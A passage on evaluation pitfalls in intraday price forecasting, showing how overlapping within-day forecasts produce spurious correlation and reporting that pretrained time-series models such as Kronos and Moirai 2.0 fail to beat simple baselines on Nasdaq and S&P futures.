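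A less obvious problem arises when researchers compare forecasts made at different times on the same day. Suppose a rule always expects high prices to fall and low prices to rise, and makes two forecasts a day. If the price happens to rise by $e_2$ between them, the rule's first forecast will be higher than its second by $e_2$. The first outcome is $e_2$ and the second is a new random change, $e_3$, so the outcomes differ by $e_2 - e_3$. Both differences contain $e_2$, which makes the forecasts and outcomes appear related even though nobody could have predicted either change. With $n$ forecasts a day and random changes with variance $\sigma^2$, the expected covariance is

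$$\frac{\sigma^2(n-1)}{2n} .$$

A similar rule, which predicted that the price would return to its recent average, had an average within-day rank correlation of 0.35 with actual 30-minute Nasdaq moves. When Upadhyay gave each one-minute return a random sign, which removes any predictable direction, the rule still scored 0.33. Kronos scored 0.19 on the same measure, although its errors were 72% larger than the no-change forecast's.

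The models came closer to success in forecasting volatility. Moirai 2.0 beat a standard volatility model by 3% for Nasdaq futures and 2% for S&P futures five minutes ahead, as measured by a loss function designed for variance forecasts. But its inputs were returns divided by a weighted average of past volatility, and that average alone beat the standard model by 4.5% for Nasdaq futures and 3.2% for S&P futures. In the September and October data, none of the pretrained models beat the standard model at any horizon.
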